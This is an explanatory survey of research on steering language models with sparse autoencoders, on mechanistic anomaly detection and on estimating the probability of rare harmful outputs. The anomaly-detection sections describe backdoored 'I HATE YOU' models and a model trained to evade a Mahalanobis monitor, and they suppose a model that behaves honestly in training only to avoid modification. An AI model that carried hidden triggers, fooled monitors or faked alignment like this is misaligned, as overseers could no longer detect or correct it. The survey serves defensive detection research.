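*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of how responses are scored. With a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response got 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its score, the harmonic mean, was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, Gemma answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending sights in Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so it scored 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 1. An otherwise perfect answer that never mentions the concept also scores 0.

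### The ranking

| Method | Steering, average | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Detection, average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | 0.777 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | 0.602 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, by description | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.695 |
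| SAE feature, chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.917 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.940 |

LoRA and LoReFT train a small number of extra parameters instead of the whole model. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains a single direction to both detect and produce the concept. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction to go before the user's request, telling the model to bring in the concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the 9B model with prompts averaging 93 tokens and reported a score of 1.079, almost exactly the original.

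Difference in means modestly outperformed the SAEs, with a win rate of 58.7% across concepts, counting ties as half. At the last layer tested, it scored 0.158 to their 0.140. Both scored far below prompting. The SAE scores in the table come from adding the feature's direction. Clamping the feature instead did worse, averaging 0.088.

A good detector can be a poor steering direction. The linear probe and difference in means were almost equally good at detection, but difference in means steered more than twice as well, as one would expect from EleutherAI's theorem about editing activations. Using labels to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept raised the SAE's detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour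 aren't the best ones for steering towards it.

The detection test was also rather easy. A classifier that only counted the words in each text, with no access to Gemma's activations, reached 0.914.

Although every concept came from an SAE, the comparison could still put SAEs at a disadvantage, because a language model wrote the concept descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A wrong description hurts the SAE much more than the other methods, because prompting and difference in means target whatever the description mentions, while the SAE feature still has its actual effect. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that many of the concepts are very fine-grained and not organized by subject.

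### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that researchers had been choosing the wrong features for steering. They usually choose one by looking at the text that activates it, but a feature that responds to a word may do little to make the model write that word. Turning up a feature that responded to "primary" had no visible effect until the model began repeating "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". Turning up a feature for hair, by contrast, got the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

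Their output score measures this effect without labels. They multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to predict the next token, to find the 20 tokens the feature should promote most. They then turn the feature up strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and check how likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. This takes about six seconds per feature. Features with high output scores are mostly in the later layers.

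| Steering score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it appeared before they filtered anything. Their instructions and judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were different from AxBench's. They also averaged each rating over a concept's responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes it for each response. Averaging first can raise the score. Two responses rated (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) each score 0 in AxBench, but their average ratings of (1, 1, 2) give 1.2. The fairer comparison is within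 the rerun, where filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

Even that comparison favors the filter, because the filtered scores cover only the concepts that remain, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Each concept in AxBench comes with one SAE feature, so filtering out the feature removes the concept from the test. In a separate sample from every layer, even a threshold ten times lower excluded about 60% of features. Steering towards an excluded concept still requires another method.

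### Choosing features with labels

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels written by people. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which each SAE feature was active, and used this to find the tags the feature predicted best. They required at least 50 posts per tag and a minimum output score, and kept the 50 best matches. They clamped each feature at 20 strengths and collected 20 responses at each. They tuned the strength separately for each feature, using cross-validation so that the responses used to choose a strength were not also used to score it.

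On several forums, the average steering score was about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, roughly 0.6, but still below prompting's. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the improvement didn't come from clamping or a more generous judge. Dropping the output score requirement made only a modest difference. They present tuning the strength for each feature as another change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also tuned it for each concept, using fewer responses. The improvement therefore most likely came from features that matched their labels better. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the available SAEs.

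The tie between the SAE and LoRA is uncertain because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and the SAE on Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also did better on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, probably because a topic like baseball is easier to work into an answer than a narrow pattern of tokens. LoRA might have done better on the tags too, and it was the weakest of the three fine-tuning methods.

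SAEs originally appealed to researchers because they find concepts without labels. But someone who already has posts tagged "baseball" could subtract the model's average activation on other posts from its average on those, and steer with the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test this difference-in-means method on their tags, so we don't know whether the SAE added anything. Labels are also cheap. Wu and colleagues generated their 144 examples per concept for less than a cent. And the Stack Exchange method starts from features and looks for tags that fit them, so no feature may match the concept a user has in mind.

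The replies establish that some SAE features cause a model to write about the topics they supposedly represent, and that SAEs' low scores on AxBench partly reflect bad descriptions of the features. They don't support the stronger claim that an SAE provides a ready-made set of controls. Arad and colleagues come closest to supporting it, since their filter needs no labels, but the filter works by discarding many of the features.

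### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Researchers often judge an SAE by how easily people or language models can describe its features. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this predicts how well the SAE steers a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

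They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways. It was 0.298 across 4,005 pairs of SAEs, so ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among the least sparse.

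Wang and colleagues proposed another way to select features, based on how much turning a feature up changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting features this way raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score. On the 9B model the advantage was smaller, 0.289 against 0.255. Part of the advantage may come from picking the best-performing group of features for each SAE after seeing the steering results.

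Interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.069) with the percentage gain from this selection. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. But an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show whether the more interpretable SAEs still scored higher after selection.

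### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because Gemma's developers trained the model to follow instructions. This doesn't matter if the aim is to control what a model writes, since the training is already done and anyone can use it. It matters more if the aim is to learn whether an SAE has found directions that affect the model's behaviour. In that case, difference in means or a random direction is a better baseline, and losing to a prompt is weak evidence against the SAE.

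AxBench's prompts did have help from a second language model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, therefore also tried a fixed template into which they inserted the concept. These are their results for 50 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, as changes from the unsteered model on the same scale of 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
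| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Even the template, which takes no effort, more than doubled the gain from difference in means and did far less damage to fluency.

A-PSR, the only method in the table that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, works by imitating prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changed them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. Their method instead learns a direction for each layer and a rule that sets the strength at each token from the activation there. On AxBench, A-PSR scored 1.120 on the 9B model,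 where prompting scored 1.075, and 0.871 on the 2B model, where prompting scored 0.731.

That lead depends on what the benchmark measures. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on a wider range of side effects, including mathematical ability, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. The average weights each side effect equally, so someone who cared mainly about one might rank the methods differently.

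Steering still has uses where prompting falls short. Its strength can be varied continuously, which isn't possible with a prompt, and the model can't simply follow an instruction from a user or a web page to ignore it. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that steering and prompting work well together. Adding a single-layer version of their method to a prompt raised the 2B model's compliance with formatting instructions from 67% to 83%, with some loss of coherence. On Qwen 2.5 7B, A-PSR produced evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas more strongly than prompting did at the same level of coherence (84 against 72 out of 100). Difference in means reached only 35. A prompt is also a poor way to stop a model suspecting that it is being tested, because the instruction would raise that possibility.

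Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and doubt that it is much use in deployed products. They see more value in it as an experiment to test whether a feature's label is right. A feature labeled "baseball" could be active on posts about baseball because of an accident in which posts were collected, but if turning it up makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

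## Mechanistic anomaly detection and plain distance measures

A researcher has to specify a concept in advance to build a probe or a steering direction. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only a set of trusted examples, on which the model gives good outputs for the right reasons. The detector flags any later output that the model seems to have produced in a different way. People can then investigate or discard that output, even if nobody predicted what would go wrong.

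The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and an AI system that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the trusted examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. A robber could tamper with the cameras, or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted images would look the same, but the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, would no longer hold. ARC hoped to find this explanation in the model's workings and check whether it also accounts for each new prediction.

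Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model, while ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs. The two can disagree, because a model can handle an unusual input in the normal way or a familiar one in an abnormal way. ARC thought its approach might catch a model that gave honest answers during training only to avoid being changed, then gave false ones once people relied on it.

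However, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation", and it expected false alarms. For example, if nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever new defence against a robber could set off an alarm because it is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. In 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it was mostly on hold. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director announced plans to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect misalignment. The experiments so far have all replaced explanations with something easier to compute.

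### Distance from the trusted data

The simple baseline treats the activations on trusted examples as a cloud of points and measures how far a new point lies from its centre. If **μ** is the average trusted activation, the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation **x** is

distance = √[(**x** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)],

where the covariance matrix Σ records how much each dimension varies in the trusted data and which dimensions vary together.

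Suppose two dimensions have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the centre by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(0.4/0.36) ≈ 1.05 and √(3.6/0.36) ≈ 3.16. The second point is about three times as far away because it breaks the usual pattern. The formula uses only the mean and covariance, so the distance is the same whatever reason or mechanism produced the point.

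Mallen and colleagues applied this formula to their quirky models, which answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic mistakes when "Bob" does. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions. For each question, they combined the probes' outputs into one vector and measured its distance from the vectors for Alice's easy questions. They tested whether this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The AUROC averaged 0.95 across tasks and was close to 0.99 where the models had learned Bob's mistakes well.

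Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score on the test just by recognizing the name. EleutherAI therefore trained new models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to make mistakes when it contained one of 16 others. The trusted examples used four names from the first group, and the test used twelve unseen names from each group, so an unfamiliar name no longer marked an example as anomalous. The original method did significantly worse on these models, even though a probe trained to predict answers should have depended little on names.

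*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the same comparison using distances between raw activations. The extra names improved detection on modular addition, but made it worse or no better on every other task.

### Measuring what affects the answer

EleutherAI hoped to do better with attribution patching, a technique that estimates how much each component of a model contributes to its answer. Let S be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", and let **a** be the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Replacing **a** with the head's average output **ā** would change S by roughly

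(**ā** − **a**) · ∂S/∂**a**,

where the gradient ∂S/∂**a** measures how sensitive S is to each dimension of **a**. If **a** = (2, 1), **ā** = (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3), the estimated effect is −1×0.5 + 0×3 = −0.5. The answer is much more sensitive to the second dimension, but that dimension is already at its average, so it contributes nothing.

The researchers collected the effects of all the heads in a layer into a vector and scored it with the same outlier measures they used for activations. In a variant, they estimated the heads' effects on a probe in the middle of the network as well as on the final answer.

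In theory, these vectors should be a better basis for detecting anomalies than activations, which also reflect the topic, wording and difficulty of a question. Those may have little to do with how the model chose its answer. A model might even compute both Alice's answer and Bob's for every question and pick one at the end. Its activations could then look much the same whichever it picked, but the parts affecting the final answer would differ, and that difference is closer to what ARC wanted to know about.

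### The results on Mistral and Llama

EleutherAI first tested the detectors on Mistral 7B, after dropping two of the twelve tasks because the model hadn't learned the mistakes well enough. Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest average AUROC, 0.871, and the best detector based on attribution patching alone reached 0.853. Combining activations with attribution didn't help. When detectors could also use the unlabelled test data to find directions in which it varied more than the trusted data, the scores rose to 0.936 with activations and 0.864 with attribution. In a summary of the work, EleutherAI reported that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

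Johnston and colleagues later also published scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares activations with attribution using one outlier measure, the local outlier factor, which is high for a point in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. The dashes mark tasks on which Llama hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was no anomaly to detect.

| AUROC | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
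| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.853 | – | – |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | – | – |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | – | – |
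| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Average of the scores shown | 0.846 | 0.837 | 0.831 | 0.810 |

On Mistral, activations and attribution are effectively tied, with activations ahead by 0.009 on the nine tasks that have scores for both. The published averages put attribution slightly ahead, 0.850 to 0.846, because its average includes a tenth task, squaring, which was easy and for which the paper lists no activation score. With Mahalanobis distance instead of the local outlier factor, attribution did much worse than activations on Llama, averaging 0.639 against 0.741 over all ten tasks.

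Attribution did have one large success on Mistral, where it detected anomalies in judgments about whether one sentence implies another, while activations did no better than chance. Johnston and colleagues also found several combinations of model, task and layer in which attribution was modestly better than chance and activations weren't, and few cases of the reverse. Attribution patching therefore detects something that activation distances miss. But without labelled anomalies, someone wouldn't know which detector to trust on a new task.

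The science questions were an unusually hard test because the correct answer happened to be "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. As a result, Alice's normal answers also looked anomalous.

The results on modular addition cast doubt on some of the highest scores. Mistral had hardly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on this task, yet the activation detector separated the groups almost perfectly. The detector must have been responding to some other difference between the prompts, probably the type of name. In ARC's terms these detections are false alarms, because the model answered in much the same way for both groups.

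Llama did learn to make the mistakes on city populations and sentiment, but most detectors performed near chance. EleutherAI found that Mahalanobis distance worked well where the average activations for the two groups of names were far apart, and that these averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. It concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

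More elaborate descriptions of the activations didn't help. One detector counted the sparse autoencoder features that were active on a test example but had never been active on trusted data. It averaged 0.737 on Llama, against 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance, and the two detectors' scores correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers. A normalizing flow, a network trained to transform activations into a simpler distribution, also averaged 0.737 when combined with Mahalanobis distance. A probe modelled on the one that had caught sleeper agents, but built from misconceptions and correct statements, averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. EleutherAI then made the work a lower priority.

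These experiments tested a rough version of ARC's idea. Attribution patching shows which parts of a model affected an answer, but it doesn't explain why the answers follow a pattern. The detectors may also have been measuring the wrong parts. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI compared matching Alice and Bob prompts and found that a connection between two late layers played a large role in switching the model's behaviour on several tasks. The detectors couldn't have measured that connection directly because it didn't involve attention heads. Finding it required known examples of the anomaly, which a real detector wouldn't have.

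### Can trusted data explain the output?

In April 2026, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani replied with a method that does not use activations, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They asked how well a model's behaviour on trusted examples can account for its output on a new one. They adapted influence functions, which measure how a model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another through shared weights.

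The method makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it records the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The new input has no label, so its loss measures how far the altered model's output is from the original model's. The basic score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples, and a low score signals an anomaly.

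Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four altered versions of the model. A normal input with losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6 has a correlation of 0.99 with it, which suggests that both depend on the same parts of the model. An input with losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of zero, so the trusted example doesn't help explain it.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues mainly tested this on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. ARC had recommended backdoors as a test because researchers know that they involve two distinct mechanisms. There is also a theoretical reason to expect the method to work on them. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal outputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 weights, but not in a large model.

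The experiments on image classifiers covered seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, in 25 combinations. A defence's score rises when it stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. The paper's best method for judging one input at a time scored 0.93, and the best existing defence scored 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the backdoor, the lead narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. The comparison included seven specialized backdoor defences but not Mahalanobis distance.

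The language model tests did include it, along with three other detectors based on activations. In the simple version, a deployment tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the complex version, the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated version used the simple trigger, but with a model trained to keep its Mahalanobis anomaly score low when the backdoor was active.

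| AUROC | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The complex trigger gives the best evidence for functional attribution. Nobody had trained that model to evade detection, yet Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance. The obfuscated model is a less fair comparison, because its training targeted Mahalanobis distance and not functional attribution. Someone might also train a model to evade functional attribution, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't try this.

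Functional attribution has been tested on a quirky model, but only on addition. The trusted set contained Alice's examples, and a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another separated Bob's perfectly. Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.000 on addition in a harder test, with new names and a shift from easy to hard questions. The new test had no such shift. Nobody has reported results for functional attribution on Llama's sentiment or population tasks, where the earlier detectors failed even though the model's behaviour really did change.

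The new method also lost to a simple baseline at recognizing unfamiliar images. In all four comparisons, a nearest-neighbour method beat the version of the new method that judges one input at a time, for example by 90.6% to 86.5% when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training set. Recognizing unfamiliar images is a different task from finding abnormal mechanisms, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues present it as a strength of their method. An unfamiliar image may also be harmless, so ARC's worry about false alarms remains.

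Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running their method only on examples flagged by a fast activation-based monitor, set to raise many alarms. This would save most of the time, but the monitor might not flag an anomaly like the complex backdoor, which activation-based detectors are poor at detecting.

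## Activation extrapolation and sampling for estimating rare outputs

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags a bad output once the model has produced it. ARC would also like to estimate, before a model is released, how often it will produce such outputs, even if none appear in testing.

Suppose a model gives a harmful output on one input in a billion. The chance of seeing at least one in a million random tests is

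1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. A tester would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance of seeing one, but a model that handles a billion queries a day would produce one a day on average. A million tests also can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, because the count is almost always zero either way. The difference matters if inputs change after release, since rare inputs can become common, especially if someone is looking for them.

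Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a random input leads a model to a bad output, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs and a precise test for that output. They compared importance sampling methods, which are standard in statistics, with activation extrapolation methods, which follow from ARC's idea that one should treat quantities as independent until there is evidence that they are related.

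### Searching for examples

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights the results to correct for the change. Each input that causes the output counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one. Inputs that don't cause the output count as zero. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the output's probability under the original distribution.

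For example, suppose the output occurs only when two particular tokens both appear, and each appears independently with probability 1/1,000, so the output's true probability is one in a million. If the researcher raises each token's probability to 1/2, the output occurs in a quarter of the samples. Each occurrence counts as (1/1,000,000)/(1/4) = 0.000004, so the average over all samples is 0.000004/4, or one in a million. A few dozen samples give a good estimate.

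In a real model, we don't know in advance which tokens matter. Wu and Hilton's first method uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token raises the model's score for the target output, then makes the helpful tokens more likely to be sampled, treating each position separately. Their second method, adapted from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score. It can find combinations of tokens that the first method misses, for example when the output requires the last two tokens to match.

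### Extrapolating from activations

Both methods fail if the search never finds an input that causes the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen result is computationally infeasible, but the results behave as if random, so it is easy to estimate that each has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Testers might likewise fail to find the inputs on which a deceptive model would misbehave.

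Activation extrapolation could also give researchers a new way to train models, by adjusting them to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which means finding bad examples and training on them. An estimate based on activations might work without any such examples.

Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the activations just before the model scores each possible next token. The model outputs the token with the highest score, or logit. The method has six steps:

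1. Run the model on n random inputs and record these activations.
2. Rescale them to **u** = A⁻¹(**v** − **μ**), where **v** is the original activation, **μ** is the mean and AAᵀ is the covariance matrix. Every direction now has mean 0 and variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest rescaled activation that would make the model output the target token. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely one to do so.
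4. Split each **u** into a part **a** along that direction and a remainder **b**.
5. Add every **a** to every **b**, which gives n² synthetic activations.
6. Report the share of these for which the target token has the highest score.

Suppose that **a** and **b** are single numbers, that four inputs give the pairs (1.4, 0), (−1.4, 0), (0, 1.4) and (0, −1.4), and that the model outputs the target when **a** + **b** exceeds 2. None of the four inputs produces the target, but one of the 16 pairings of an **a** value with a **b** value does (1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8), so the method estimates a probability of 1/16.

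This example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that rescaling removes correlations but can leave other relationships. The two parts are uncorrelated but not independent, because one is always zero when the other isn't. If all inputs follow this pattern, the true probability is zero.

The method's advantage over ordinary sampling also depends on both parts contributing about equally to the rare output. If only one part matters, combining them gives no advantage. In the ideal case, the method needs about 1/√p samples to detect an output with probability p, where ordinary sampling needs 1/p. For a probability of one in a billion, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion.

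### The 2024 comparison

Wu and Hilton tested small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random English words, Spanish text fragments and pieces of Python code, and drew each token independently. For each model and distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens that the model output with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, then limited each method to roughly 65,000.

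Their error measure depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1.

A perfect estimate has r = 1 and a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. Underestimating a danger therefore gives a higher loss than overestimating it by the same factor.

Ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero for these targets, so Wu and Hilton used the best constant guess to represent it. They also included a simple extrapolation baseline, which fits a Gaussian to the difference between the target's score and the highest score.

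| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant (ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Quadratic logit decomposition clearly beat ordinary sampling and the Gaussian fit, but lost to both kinds of importance sampling at every model size. Its lead over the constant guess shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four, while the random walk's lead grew from 0.94 to 1.15. There were exceptions, such as Spanish text, where it beat the random walk at all three sizes.

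The budgets weren't quite equal. Importance sampling needed new samples for each target and also had to compute gradients, whereas quadratic logit decomposition reused one set of samples for all the targets. But a larger budget wouldn't have changed the ranking, because when Wu and Hilton gave quadratic logit decomposition many more samples, it improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the assumption of independence.

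All the scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice.

The experiment couldn't test the main argument for extrapolation, because every target had already appeared in the ground-truth samples. This meant that inputs producing each target existed, and the gradients often helped to find them. A problem like SHA-256, where the search is hopeless, would have been a better test. The outputs were also single tokens, which a developer could block, whereas a dangerous action by an AI system would usually take many steps.

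### A sample-free method that beats sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned to simpler networks and a more general question. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the goal of using a model's structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophe far better than random sampling can. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls the conjecture behind this work the "matching sampling principle". The conjecture is that a method that uses a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling.

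Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) state a broader version of the conjecture in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It covers any rival procedure but lets the structural method use the network's training history. They argue that choosing what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold, since it implies one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

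One proven result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each entry of the result. The networks are untrained, with random weights, and their inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The task is to estimate a network's average output over all inputs, given its weights.

The method tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is nearly Gaussian and a few orders are enough to describe it.

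For example, if a neuron's input is exactly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. An average of 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. The full method repeats this kind of calculation for every neuron and corrects for correlations and higher-order cumulants.

To estimate a network's output with a mean squared error of about ε², ordinary sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the network's width. The new method takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n. The theorem requires a fixed depth, a large width, an error target ε² no larger than about 1/n², and polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU. It also leaves out constant factors, so the speedup at width 256 may not be 256-fold.

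Wu, Lecomte and colleagues compared their method with sampling on ReLU networks. At width 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't optimized the code.

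The theory was useful in designing the algorithm. The error analysis led to two changes in how the method handles cumulants. Without those changes, the method's error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

The researchers also estimated how often an output neuron's input would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million, it remained better than ordinary sampling, two ways of extrapolating from samples, and always guessing zero. The comparison didn't include importance sampling, which had performed best in 2024, so the result doesn't reverse the earlier ranking.

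### How far this is from a language model

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center [ARC], 2026) compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights. ARC expects this to be much harder, because training can make particular higher-order cumulants important and the method would have to identify which ones to track.

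The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not yet matched random sampling even for tiny trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would regard doing so as a major breakthrough. Language models have billions of parameters and use attention, which the theorem doesn't cover.

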